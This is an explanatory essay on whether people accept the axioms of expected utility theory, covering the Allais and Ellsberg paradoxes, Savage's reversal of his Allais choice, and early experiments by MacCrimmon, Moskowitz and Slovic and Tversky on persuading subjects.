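# Do people accept the axioms of expected utility once their violations are explained to them?

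## What do the axioms require, and which common choices break them?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk, where the results of options depend partly on chance. It rests on a small set of axioms, or rules about how a person's preferences should fit together. Most of the axioms look sensible on first reading, yet many people make choices that break them. Since the 1950s, economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued over what people do when they learn of such a conflict. Some may correct the choice, while others may give up the axiom or keep both and put up with the contradiction.

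### Lotteries and utility

The theory treats a risky option as a lottery: a list of prizes, each with a stated probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. A ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails is a lottery. So is $36 for certain, a lottery with one prize at probability 1. Each prize gets a number, its utility, which measures how much the person wants it. The person should then rank lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. For prizes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ this is

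p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Utility need not be proportional to money. Suppose someone's utility for a sum of money is its square root. The coin ticket then has an expected utility of 5 (half of 10), while $36 for certain has a utility of 6. This person takes the $36 even though the ticket pays $50 on average. The theory allows this because it treats caution about risk as a matter of taste. Usually, only a set of two or more choices can conflict with the theory, and it does so when no single set of utilities can account for all of them.

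The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for expected utility theory in the 1940s. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) gives a later, simpler version, in which a person's preferences satisfy three conditions exactly when some utility function represents them by expected utility. The preferences must form a complete and transitive ranking, be continuous (roughly, no prize is infinitely better or worse than another), and satisfy the independence axiom. Anyone who accepts all three conditions is therefore committed to expected utility, and anyone whose choices fit no such utility function has violated at least one of them. The zero point and unit of the utility scale can be chosen freely, as with temperature, which makes the algebra below easier.

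### Four rules

Transitivity requires that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. The usual argument for it is the "money pump", which the economist Chris Starmer (2004) describes in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*. Someone who prefers q to r, r to s and s to q, and who owns q, will pay a little to swap q for s, pay again to swap s for r, and pay a third time to get q back. Starmer doubts that such arguments can support the whole of expected utility theory, because other economists have shown that preferences can break most of the standard rules without exposing a person to a money pump.

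One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every prize level, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The rule is to prefer the dominating lottery, for example a 50% chance of $100 over a 40% chance of $100. Expected utility theory implies this rule for anyone who prefers more money to less. Few principles in the field have such firm support. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a theory whose core formula allowed some choices of dominated lotteries, and added a preliminary step in which people discard any dominated option they notice. According to Starmer, leading theorists regarded the formula's violations of dominance as a fatal flaw.

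The independence axiom is the contested one. If a person prefers lottery p to lottery q, then that person should prefer a mixture of p with any third lottery r to the same mixture of q with r. In symbols, for any α strictly between 0 and 1,

p is preferred to q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is preferred to αq + (1 − α)r.

Someone who would rather have a week in Rome than a week in Oslo should also prefer a coin flip between Rome and nothing to a coin flip between Oslo and nothing. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the classic defence in 1952. He argued that tails can have no bearing on the choice, because the person gets nothing on tails either way, so the choice depends only on whether they prefer Rome or Oslo. This defence depends on the prizes being mutually exclusive. Fishburn and Wakker explain the contrast with ordinary goods in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*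 (1995). A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but nobody receives two prizes from one lottery, so, according to the argument, one prize cannot raise or lower the value of another.

Leonard Savage, the statistician who extended the theory to cases without stated probabilities, called his counterpart of this axiom the sure-thing principle. It requires that a choice between two options not depend on events in which both give the same outcome. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate it with a race among three horses. One gamble pays $3 if the first horse wins, nothing if the second wins and $7 if the third wins; another pays $3, $1 and $5. Both pay $3 if the first horse wins, so raising that payment to $4 in both gambles should not change anyone's preference between them.

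Savage illustrated the rule with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and therefore buys it without knowing who will win. The story is persuasive, but it does not quite match the formal rule. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that the businessman compares only two acts, buying and not buying, whereas the formal rule links a preference between one pair of acts to a preference between another pair. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, treat the businessman's principle as an informal idea that Savage used to justify the formal one. So a person may accept the story without accepting everything the formal rule requires.

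Independence and the sure-thing principle are easy to confuse, and Mongin finds that participants in the debates of the 1950s often confused them. Independence applies to lotteries with stated probabilities, while the sure-thing principle applies to events, such as which horse wins, whether or not anyone can assign them probabilities. Fishburn and Wakker set out the extra assumptions that make the two equivalent: every event has a known probability, the person cares only about the chance of each prize and not which event delivers it, and there are events of every probability. Without such assumptions, the sure-thing principle does not imply expected utility theory.

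### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in 1952, for a Paris conference on risk. It consists of two choices, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Prizes and probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1A | 100 for certain |
| 1B | 500 with probability 10%; 100 with probability 89%; nothing with probability 1% |
| 2A | 100 with probability 11%; nothing with probability 89% |
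| 2B | 500 with probability 10%; nothing with probability 90% |

Many people choose 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A. Option 1B pays 139 million on average, but it carries a small risk of winning nothing, while 1A guarantees 100 million. Option 2B looks better than 2A because its prize is larger and the chances of winning are nearly the same.

No utility function fits both choices. Only three prizes appear, so only three utilities matter, and the freedom to fix the scale allows u(0) = 0 and u(500) = 1. Write v for u(100), a number between 0 and 1. The expected utilities are then:

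- 1A: v
- 1B: 0.10 + 0.89v
- 2A: 0.11v
- 2B: 0.10

Option 1A has a higher expected utility than 1B when v > 0.10 + 0.89v, which simplifies to 0.11v > 0.10. Option 2A has a higher expected utility than 2B under the same condition. Both choices therefore depend on whether v exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. A cautious person with v = 0.95 should choose 1A and 2A, and a bolder one with v = 0.85 should choose 1B and 2B. The difference in expected utility between A and B is also the same in both choices, for example 0.0045 in favor of A at v = 0.95. Choosing 1A and 2B would require 0.11v to be both greater and less than 0.10.

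This combination is called the Allais pattern. The person chooses the safe option when it is certain, but the risky one when the shared prize is removed. The reverse pattern, choosing 1B and 2A, also violates the theory.

Savage found a way to make the source of the conflict visible. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
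|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 2A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2B | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay 100 million under both 1A and 1B, and nothing under both 2A and 2B. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Under the sure-thing principle, those tickets should not affect either choice, so anyone who picks 1A should also pick 2A. Pawitan and Lee observe that the principle does not determine which choice to change. Someone who picked 1A and 2B could become consistent by switching to either 2A or 1B.

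However, the tickets were not part of Allais's problem, which stated probabilities without specifying events. A person could in principle care how the prizes line up on the tickets. Fishburn and Wakker note that adding tickets is legitimate only if we assume that only the chances of the prizes matter.

The argument from the independence axiom doesn't use tickets, but it assumes that a two-stage lottery is equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Mongin introduces an auxiliary lottery, L, which pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. An 11% chance of playing L gives a 10% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing. So 1B is equivalent to an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of 100 million, while 1A is equivalent to an 11% chance of 100 million and an 89% chance of 100 million. Likewise, 2B is equivalent to an 11% chance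 of L and otherwise nothing, while 2A is an 11% chance of 100 million and otherwise nothing. By independence, a person's choice in each pair should follow their preference between L and 100 million for certain.

The extra assumption is that a lottery whose prize is another lottery is no better or worse than a single lottery with the same final chances. A person who shows the Allais pattern could reject this assumption and keep independence. Branch independence, a narrower rule, applies to the problem without it. This rule requires that the preference between two lotteries not reverse when an outcome they share at the same probability is replaced with another shared outcome. The Allais problem makes such a replacement when it swaps an 89% chance of 100 million for an 89% chance of nothing.

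### Ellsberg's urn

In the Allais problem, people are told the probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that cast doubt on whether people act on probabilities at all when they aren't told them. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and each of the other 60 is black or yellow, but people aren't told how many there are of each. Someone draws one ball at random, and there are four possible bets.

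| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow (60 with black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. Yellow pays the same within each pair (nothing in I and II, $100 in III and IV), so the sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers I to II to also prefer III to IV.

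The usual choices are also inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities. Let r, b and y stand for the person's probabilities of red, black and yellow. Each bet pays either $100 or $0, so the better bet is the one more likely to win. Preferring I to II therefore means that r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III means that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r, which is a contradiction. It remains when r is known to be one third, because b would then have to be both below and above one third. The contradiction holds for any utility function that ranks $100 above $0.

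The chance of winning is known for bet I (one third) and bet IV (two thirds). For bet II it could be anything from zero to two thirds, and for bet III anything from one third to certainty. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known chances over unknown ones that no single probability assignment can explain.

Ellsberg also gave a version with two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and the other holds exactly 50 of each. He put the choice to people informally, and most preferred to bet on the 50–50 urn whether the winning colour was red or black. If those preferences reflected probabilities, red and black in the unknown urn would each have a probability below one half, so the two would add up to less than 1. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which also violates the axioms.

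### Mistake or intention?

The algebra shows that the choices conflict with the axioms, but not whether the choices or the axioms are at fault. According to Mongin, Allais meant his problem as an argument about how a rational person chooses, so he saw no error in a prudent person taking 1A and 2B. Savage made those choices when Allais gave him the problem, but later called one of them an error.

Their disagreement suggests a distinction between two kinds of violation that look the same in a record of choices. A violation is a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the axiom and how the choices conflict with it, and intentional if the person understands this and still maintains it.

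In *Questions in Decision Theory*, Itzhak Gilboa (2010) defines a way of behaving as rational for a person if that person does not wish to change it after being shown an analysis of it. The analysis must not add new facts. A gambler who regrets a losing bet has learned how the bet came out, so that regret is not a sign of irrationality. Regret indicates irrationality only when a theoretical argument produces it, as when someone learns that their preferences are circular.

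Gilboa's reason for the test is practical. If people want to change their choices once they understand the theory, then teaching it helps them by their own standards. If they don't, teaching will not eliminate the behaviour, and theorists should revise the theory. On this view, each axiom's status is an empirical question, and the answer may differ with education, profession or culture. Theorists commonly regard transitivity as more basic than independence, but Gilboa would test even that ranking empirically.

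Gilboa acknowledges that this test has an awkward consequence. Suppose two people, A and B, give the Allais answers, and a theorist explains the independence axiom to them. A understands it and wants to change her choice, while B understands nothing and keeps the original choice. Under the test, A was irrational and B was rational. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether people reject an axiom, because B hasn't rejected anything. The definition of an intentional violation given above is therefore stricter than Gilboa's test and excludes B's choice.

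Milton Friedman and Savage argued in 1952 that the appeal of the axioms was indirect evidence that people's behaviour follows them. In Starmer's reconstruction, they reason that if a person accepts an axiom as a principle they would not deliberately violate, that person probably follows it. This inference depends on the assumption that people rarely act against principles they would not deliberately violate, which is a claim about human behaviour and needs evidence.

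Starmer cites evidence against this argument. Savage was as committed to the sure-thing principle as anyone could be, yet he violated it when he first met the Allais problem. A critic might reply that Savage was wrong to adopt the principle, so Starmer adds a case involving a principle that almost everyone accepts, that a mere change of wording should not alter a decision. Tversky and Kahneman told two groups about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could choose a programme that would save 200 for certain, and 72% chose it over a gamble. The other group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22% chose it over the same gamble. In a later article on the argument, *Normative notions in descriptive dialogues* (2005), Starmer judged it questionable and at best incomplete.

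A person can find an axiom appealing and still make choices that break it, so those choices do not show that the person finds it unappealing. Evidence about acceptance has to connect people's choices to their judgement of the axiom. Gilboa mentions one way to do this, which is to give people the same decision before and after they see the analysis and compare their choices. A person who switches may have recognised a mistake, or may only be deferring to the experimenter. A person who does not switch may have considered the axiom and rejected it, or may be in B's position.

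## How did Savage justify reversing his own choice?

Savage left a short account of the reasoning that led him to reverse one of his own answers to Allais's problem.

### The Paris conference

The CNRS, the French national research centre, hosted a conference on the theory of risk in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952. Savage presented his axioms there, and Samuelson defended the independence axiom. Their main opponents were Allais, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat, all Frenchmen trained in engineering and economics. Allais and Savage had already been arguing by post. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, traces their letters back to December 1951, when Savage apparently asked Allais to comment on his book manuscript.

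Allais put his problem to Savage during a lunch break. Mongin found that the conference proceedings never mention this, so historians have had to piece the episode together from other evidence. Allais published the problem in 1953.

Mongin rejects a story that circulates among decision theorists, in which the early supporters of expected utility theory took it to describe how people behave, then retreated to claiming that it describes how people ought to behave when Allais proved them wrong. The proceedings of the Paris conference support Mongin. Samuelson said there that he had given up the theory's empirical validity and would defend "its normative interest". Allais agreed that the open question was whether a rational man should follow the theory, and added: "The problem lies here and nowhere else." Savage had treated the theory as a description of behaviour in a 1948 paper with Friedman,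 but in Paris he was already presenting his axioms as principles that nobody would deliberately contravene, so his view had changed before he faced Allais's problem.

Heukelom instead thinks the two sides had irreconcilable ideas about knowledge. Savage used axioms as general characterisations, while Allais treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute. The remarks at the conference fit Mongin's reading better, because Allais said there that Savage's theory was not about real people, and Savage did not object. But the two readings are closer than they look, because Allais also wanted to use observation to find out what rationality is.

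### The first eleven tickets

Savage gave his account in his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*; this report uses the second edition (Savage, 1972). He restated Allais's problem in dollars, replacing 100 million francs with $500,000 and 500 million with $2.5 million. (Both sums would be about ten times as large in 2020 money.) His immediate choices were 1A and 2B.

Before defending his change of mind, Savage conceded that anyone who still holds preferences that conflict with the sure-thing principle "after thorough deliberation" must abandon or modify the principle. He compared this with the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who replaced the rule of maximising average winnings with one based on utility because the old rule led to unacceptable choices. Savage didn't expect deduction to help much. He thought a person has to look at each troubling case and decide whether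 to keep the first impression or accept what the theory implies.

He then worked through the case using the 100-ticket table:

1. If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, his choice makes no difference in either problem, so he can concentrate on tickets 1 to 11, where the two problems are the same.
2. Both problems now depend on one question. Would he give up an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million?
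3. He would not. So he prefers 1A to 1B, as before, and 2A to 2B, contrary to his first reaction.

Savage thought that the reduction to a single question had a claim to "universality, or objectivity", but his answer expressed only his own taste. The gamble pays about $2.27 million on average, and someone who prefers it to the gift should choose 1B and 2B.

Savage concluded that in reversing his preference between 2A and 2B he had "corrected an error". He granted that preferences, being subjective, cannot be wrong in one important sense, but held that they can be wrong in another. He gave the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling next to such a sum. Then the man reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realises that he has made an error.

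Dietrich and colleagues point out that the example has the same structure as the Allais problem. A difference feels smaller when it comes on top of something large. A 90% chance of winning nothing seems hardly worse than an 89% chance, while a 1% chance seems much worse than no chance. But the car buyer could just as well decide that he is too stingy about small purchases and that the radio is worth $93.85. Savage doesn't explain why viewing the radio as a separate purchase is the right way to judge it, or why viewing the gambles in terms of the eleven tickets is the right way to judge them.

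### What the table takes for granted

Savage reasons that if one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, his choice makes no difference, so he can decide by considering tickets 1 to 11 alone. This inference is the sure-thing principle, and he says himself that his reasoning amounts to repeated use of it. The table therefore cannot prove the principle to someone who doubts it, but it can show them what the principle requires in this case and let them judge whether it still appeals to them.

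Allais had a reason to resist this argument. The person chooses before the draw, when the last 89 tickets determine whether $500,000 is guaranteed or unlikely, even though the choice makes no difference once ticket 50 has come up. Allais made this reply to Samuelson at the conference, and in his 1953 article he stressed the "considerable difference" between reasoning before and after part of the uncertainty has gone. A person can agree with every entry in Savage's table and still think that the last 89 tickets matter at the moment of choice.

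There is also the question of why the tickets line up as they do. The economist Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that other arrangements fit Allais's probabilities equally well. For example, the ten winning tickets of 2B could move to the end:

| Option | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2B, rearranged | $0 | $0 | $2,500,000 |

The chances are unchanged, but the two options share an outcome only on tickets 12 to 90. Crossing out those tickets no longer leaves the same problem as it does for 1A and 1B. Mongin calls Savage's argument specious for this reason.

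That verdict seems too harsh. Suppose a person chooses 2A when the tickets are arranged as in Savage's table and 2B when they are arranged as in Hagen's. Both versions of 2B offer the same chances, so if only chances matter, the person should be indifferent between them. But then the person would prefer the rearranged 2B to 2A, and 2A to the original 2B, while being indifferent between the two versions of 2B, so the preferences would run in a circle. To keep both choices, the person has to give up either transitivity or the assumption that only chances matter. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposes refocusing the Allais–Savage debate on these two principles. Savage thought it self-evident that the arrangement of the tickets didn't matter, and someone who agrees with him needs only one arrangement that exposes the conflict.

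Hagen's table is better evidence about psychology. Savage's reversal depended on seeing the two problems side by side in a form that makes them look identical, and most arrangements of the tickets would not have had that effect.

Savage's question about the gift itself influences the choice. Allais worded 2A as a small chance of a large prize, but Savage's question turns it into an outright gift, so certainty, which had first made 1A attractive, now favours 2A as well. If he had instead trusted his preference for 2B and carried it back through the same table, he would have chosen 1B, so nobody can tell from the table alone which preference was the real one.

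In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that people construct their preferences. He describes an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing in a given case. If Shafer is right, the table gave Savage a reason to form a preference for 2A, which he may not have had before he drew it up.

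### Why the second choice gave way

Dietrich and colleagues examine Savage's account as a piece of reasoning, with an objection by the philosopher John Broome in mind. Broome doubts that people who believe rationality requires something of them can then reason their way to meeting the requirement, as many writers on rationality assume. Believing that preferences should be consistent doesn't give anybody a new preference. Also, a person with contradictory preferences has to lose one, and in Broome's account reasoning can only add attitudes.

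In their reconstruction, Savage escapes the objection because he thinks only about the gambles, not about what rationality requires. He reasons roughly like this: assuming one of the first eleven tickets is drawn, rather 2A than 2B; assuming any other ticket is drawn, one is as good as the other; one of the first eleven may be drawn; so, rather 2A than 2B. Most people can follow this reasoning even if they have never heard of an axiom.

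Savage now has a new preference for 2A but still has his old preference for 2B. On this reconstruction, the old preference fades automatically, through a process he can observe but doesn't carry out. The evidence is a passage elsewhere in the book about circular preferences, where Savage writes that when he considers three such preferences side by side, he finds that at least one of them is no longer a preference.

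Dietrich and colleagues think Savage's preference for 2B faded, while his new preference for 2A lasted, because he approved of one way of describing the problem. Calling the preference for 2B a gut reaction isn't enough to explain the difference, since the preference for 2A also rests on one, his liking for the $500,000 gift. Savage's theory treats every decision as a table of events and outcomes and only then derives probabilities from preferences, so it's no surprise that he trusted what he felt when he looked at a table.

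They also looked for an ordinary mistake behind his first preference for 2B and found none. The problem stated the prizes and probabilities explicitly, and nothing suggests that he misread them. He showed no weakness of will and made no error in reasoning, since he had chosen without reasoning. At most, he had failed to notice that a different description would make him feel differently.

This matters for a branch of behavioural economics that aims to help people choose better by their own standards. Its practitioners commonly assume that each person has consistent underlying preferences, which inattention, poor information or lack of self-control distorts. Savage's reversal gives that assumption no support, because removing such distortions would have left his inconsistent choices in place. He admitted that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to them. Another person might follow all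 of his reasoning and then find that the new preference fades, or that the old one returns when they see the original wording again.

The four-stage reconstruction is partly guesswork, since it expands a few sentences that Savage wrote afterward. The negative finding is safer because it depends only on the fact that he identified no mistake in how he first came to prefer 2B.

### Allais's reasons for the pattern

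Allais gave two reasons for choosing 1A and 2B. The first is that a very prudent person may refuse to risk a guaranteed fortune but may reasonably take more risk when no option is safe, for instance by choosing the higher average payment.

Savage's book contains a possible reply, although he aimed it at a different objection. He observed that a cash prize is much like a lottery ticket, because nobody knows what will become of the person who receives it. Someone who chooses 1A is sure to get $500,000, but not sure how it will affect their life. This weakens the idea that 1A differs in kind from the other options, but it doesn't show that a prudent person is wrong to care about a guaranteed sum, which at least rules out going home with nothing.

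Allais's other reason is that chances can complement one another. A person may value 11 chances in 100 of winning 100 million francs differently depending on whether the other 89 chances also pay 100 million or pay nothing. Allais could accept Samuelson's point that nobody receives two prizes from one lottery and still argue that all the chances exist together before the draw, so a person may value them as a whole.

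Morlat put an example to the Paris conference that shows how this might work without a certain prize. (Allais himself seems never to have used it.) It again has two choices:

| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| First choice, riskier | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| Second choice, safer | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
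| Second choice, riskier | 50% | – | – | 50% |

Morlat reported that many reasonable people took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. In both choices, the riskier option adds one percentage point to the chance of death and turns a 50% chance of 2,000 francs into a 50% chance of a million. The choices differ only in a part shared by both options, which is a 48% chance of 1,000 francs in the first choice and a 48% chance of the guillotine in the second. Expected utility theory therefore requires the same answer in both. Yet an extra 1% risk of death seems serious to someone who is almost safe and minor to someone who will die about half the time anyway. No option in the example guarantees survival, although a 1% risk of death comes close to certain survival.

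Mongin considers complementarity the more general of Allais's two reasons but the less natural, because it requires comparing options across the two choices, which people rarely do while deciding. They might think of it later, when they try to justify their choices. Allais relied mostly on certainty and left complementarity out of several of his later texts.

It is also unclear how much the two reasons prove. Mongin separates a weak conclusion, that a rational person may depart from expected utility theory, from a strong one, that in some circumstances a rational person must. Consistency neither requires nor forbids a taste for certainty, and the same is true of caution in general. So Allais's reasons can show that the pattern isn't irrational, but they don't show that people who choose 1A and 2A are irrational. The weak conclusion was enough to answer Samuelson, who had claimed that the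 axioms followed from the very idea of rationality under risk.

### Rationality by experiment

Allais also argued that deriving expected utility theory from a set of axioms does not settle whether rationality requires it, since one can still ask whether a rational person must accept the axioms. He offered an abstract definition of rationality with three conditions: a person's choices form an ordering, the person uses objective probabilities where they exist, and the person respects first-order stochastic dominance. These conditions do not imply expected utility theory. A defender of the theory could answer that the list is too short, but the two sides would then still disagree about what rationality requires.

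Allais therefore proposed an "experimental definition of rationality", which meant finding people whom everyone agrees to be rational and observing how they choose. Mongin concludes from Allais's scattered remarks that he meant people whose choices follow general rules they are prepared to defend, and who don't change their minds when challenged. Such a person who chose 1A and 2B would be committing an intentional violation, as described in the first section.

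Allais tested the idea in 1952. He sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents, gave a shorter version to members of his Paris seminar, and kept about a hundred sets of answers for analysis. When he published some results in 1979, he reported that 46% of the answers to his famous problem violated expected utility theory. That is a lot of violations from people he had picked for their good judgement, but more than half of the answers obeyed the theory, which fits the weak conclusion better than the strong one.

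A more basic defect is that the poll didn't show whether respondents had thought through their choices. Allais chose them largely for their reputation and education, which don't establish this. Most of the questions were meant to measure utility, and the answers to the paired gambles don't show whether a respondent had a considered rule about certainty or would have changed an answer after seeing Savage's table.

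Savage and Allais both thought the axioms should be tested by reflection, but they disagreed about whose reflection counts. Savage meant each person to test their own principles. Dietrich and colleagues think that he could have kept recommending the sure-thing principle even if others had reflected as carefully as he had and rejected it. Allais would have counted the considered choices of such people as evidence about rationality, provided that an experimenter could identify such people.

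## What did the first persuasion experiments find?

Allais's questionnaire left out the step Savage considered decisive, in which a person sees that their choices conflict with the axioms and decides what to give up. Between 1968 and 1979, a few researchers ran experiments that included it. They gave people Allais's problem or a close variant, showed them reasons for and against the independence axiom, and recorded what people then chose or endorsed. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of work from 1971 to 1975, listed challenges to the acceptability of utility theory's axioms as one of the changes under way in the field.

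The experiments gave conflicting answers. In some, people moved towards the axiom, while in another most people ended up violating it. The results seem to depend a lot on how the experimenters got their subjects to reflect.

### Executives and an interviewer

The series began with MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, who examined a version of the theory built on personal probability and utility. His subjects were 38 business executives, and he dressed up the problems as financial decisions. He tested five postulates, each with its own experiment. For independence he used a variant of the Allais problem, and Mongin describes the procedure:

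1. The executives chose an option in each of the two pairs.
2. They read two prepared answers, which supposedly came from other people in a similar experiment. One answer chose 1B and 2B and defended this with a paraphrase of the independence axiom. The other chose 1A and 2B and appealed to the value of certainty.
3. They wrote down which answer they preferred and why.
4. After repeating all this twice with small variations, MacCrimmon interviewed them face to face. He checked that they had understood the experiment and asked what they thought of the competing reasons, including any of their own.

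During the interviews, the executives' answers moved towards the axiom. Taken at face value, this supports Savage, because people who broke the axiom changed their minds once they had thought about it properly.

However, both prepared answers defended 2B, and neither defended Savage's choice of 1A and 2A. They differed only in the first pair, where the answer supporting the axiom gave up the certain prize for a gamble. A cautious executive who agreed with the axiom therefore had to pick between an answer that defended a gamble he disliked and one that defended violating the axiom. His written preference would have reflected his taste for risk as well as his opinion of the axiom.

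Mongin criticizes the variant for a different reason. MacCrimmon specified which events produced each prize, as Savage did with his tickets, so the executives were, strictly speaking, responding to something closer to the sure-thing principle than to the independence axiom.

The interview is the most serious difficulty. To find intentional violations, an experimenter has to make sure that people understand the problem, but explaining it can also persuade them. Suppose an executive says that he took 1A because it is safe and 2B because its prize is larger. To check that he has read the problem correctly, the interviewer might point out that within each pair, 89 of the 100 chances pay the same amount whichever option he takes. This is a fact about the problem, but it is also most of Savage's argument for changing one of the choices. The executive may hear it as advice, particularly if the interviewer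 keeps returning to the answer that broke the rule. His final answer alone does not show whether he understood something new or went along with a person who seemed to know better.

One way to tell whether people have adopted an axiom as a rule or merely revised an answer is to see whether they apply it to new problems. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment on probability judgements in which subjects gave optimal answers once the researchers told them the correct response, but did not apply what they had learned when the task changed. MacCrimmon's interviews came at the end, so his executives had no further problems on which to show whether they had adopted the axiom.

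### Letting subjects talk to each other

In 1974 Herbert Moskowitz published an experiment based on MacCrimmon's design, in which subjects chose once before seeing the reasons and again afterwards. He added a comparison of identical problems presented in different visual forms, which anticipated later research on framing, the effect of a problem's description on the choice. He also added a stage in which subjects discussed the reasons freely with each other before choosing again. In the second round their choices moved towards expected utility theory, but a significant proportion still made the Allais choices.

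A discussion among subjects removes some of the pressure that an interviewer exerts, because no expert leads it, but it adds pressure from the group. If one confident person persuades five others, counting their answers as six separate judgements overstates the evidence. The discussion could also move people either toward or away from the axioms, depending on who takes part.

Mongin counts the result as upholding the paradox. But choices shifted toward Savage's position, so a defender of the axiom could cite the same result. The shift is evidence on whether reflection brings people closer to the theory, while even a few people who understood the argument and rejected it would be enough to support Allais's weak conclusion, that a rational person may depart from the theory. The people who kept their choices in Moskowitz's experiment might include some who understood and rejected the argument,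 but they might also include those who had followed the discussion least well, like B in Gilboa's example, who kept his choice because he had understood nothing.

### An argument against one's own choice

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky objected to the interview and published a study without one in 1974. They gave 29 subjects Allais's problem, stated in probabilities instead of MacCrimmon's events. Each subject then read an argument against the choices they had just made and chose again. People who had violated the axiom read a case for it in the style of Savage, and people who had obeyed it read a case for violating it in the style of Allais.

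After reading the argument, 17 of the 29 made the Allais choices, so violations were still the most common pattern. This was the best evidence up to then that people do not regard the Allais pattern as a slip.

Every subject read an argument against their own first choice, so those who wanted to please the experimenter would have switched. A wish to please therefore can't explain why anyone kept to the Allais pattern after reading the argument for the axiom.

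The experiment can't rule out inertia, however, because the second round repeated the first, and people could have given the answers they remembered without reconsidering them. The argument for the axiom may have failed to convince people, or some may have only skimmed it.

The 17 people may also have been in different positions. Anyone who began with the Allais choices, read the case for the axiom and kept those choices is at least a candidate for an intentional violation. But anyone who began in line with the axiom and switched to the Allais choices had read only Allais's side. They may have been persuaded that certainty matters without ever seeing the argument for the axiom, so they don't yet meet the definition. The final total doesn't separate the two groups, and only the number who kept the Allais choices bears directly on whether explaining the axiom works.

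The study was also small, and the choices were hypothetical. In a sample of 29, a share of 59% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 75% among people of the same kind, so it would be rash to conclude that most such people reject the axiom. (The next section turns to a later experiment that repeated the design with money at stake and more subjects.)

Slovic and Tversky changed the wording of the problem as well as leaving out the interview, so the missing interview alone may not explain why their result differs from MacCrimmon's. Mongin thinks that stating only the probabilities could have pushed the final choices towards the Allais pattern. Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, also found that the display matters, since the pattern disappeared when outcomes were split into separate entries. For instance, a certain $1 million could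 be listed as an 89% chance of $1 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. Splitting leaves the prizes and chances unchanged but makes the shared part of the two options easy to see.

### When the arguments came first

Slovic and Tversky then ran a second study with 39 other people, using the same problems and arguments. This time the subjects rated the arguments on a numerical scale before making any choices.

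| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 29 | 39 |
| Order of events | Choices, argument, choices again | Ratings of arguments, then choices |
| Arguments each person read | The one against his or her own choices | Both |
| Outcome | 17 ended with the Allais pattern | Ratings tended to favour Allais's side, but choices clearly followed the axiom |

The second study contradicts the first, since most people obeyed the axiom. Its own results also conflict, because these people tended to rate the argument for violating the axiom higher and then obeyed it anyway. Savage had done the opposite in Paris, when he violated the principle despite believing in it.

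Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion, and according to Mongin they didn't know how to reconcile the two studies. The differences in procedure suggest some explanations, but Slovic and Tversky couldn't test any of them with their data.

The first possible explanation is commitment. People in the first study had already taken a position before they saw the counterargument, so those who had chosen 1A and 2B had some motive to find that choice sensible. People in the second study hadn't taken a position yet. If commitment explains the difference, the 17 Allais choices partly measure reluctance to back down, and the second study better shows what people choose after hearing both sides. But commitment should make people stick to any first choice, including one that obeyed the axiom, so it wouldn't explain why the Allais pattern was common to begin with.

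Order could also have mattered through framing. People in the first study saw the problem without any arguments and formed an impression of it in which 1A stood out as the only safe option. People in the second study read a case for the axiom before choosing, and such a case has to point out what the options have in common. They may therefore have seen the problem much as Savage did after he drew up his table. If so, the argument changed their choices by redescribing the problem, whether or not they found it convincing. That would explain why the choices did not match the ratings. A reader can think that Allais makes the better case and still find 2B less attractive after seeing that the 89% chance is the same on both sides.

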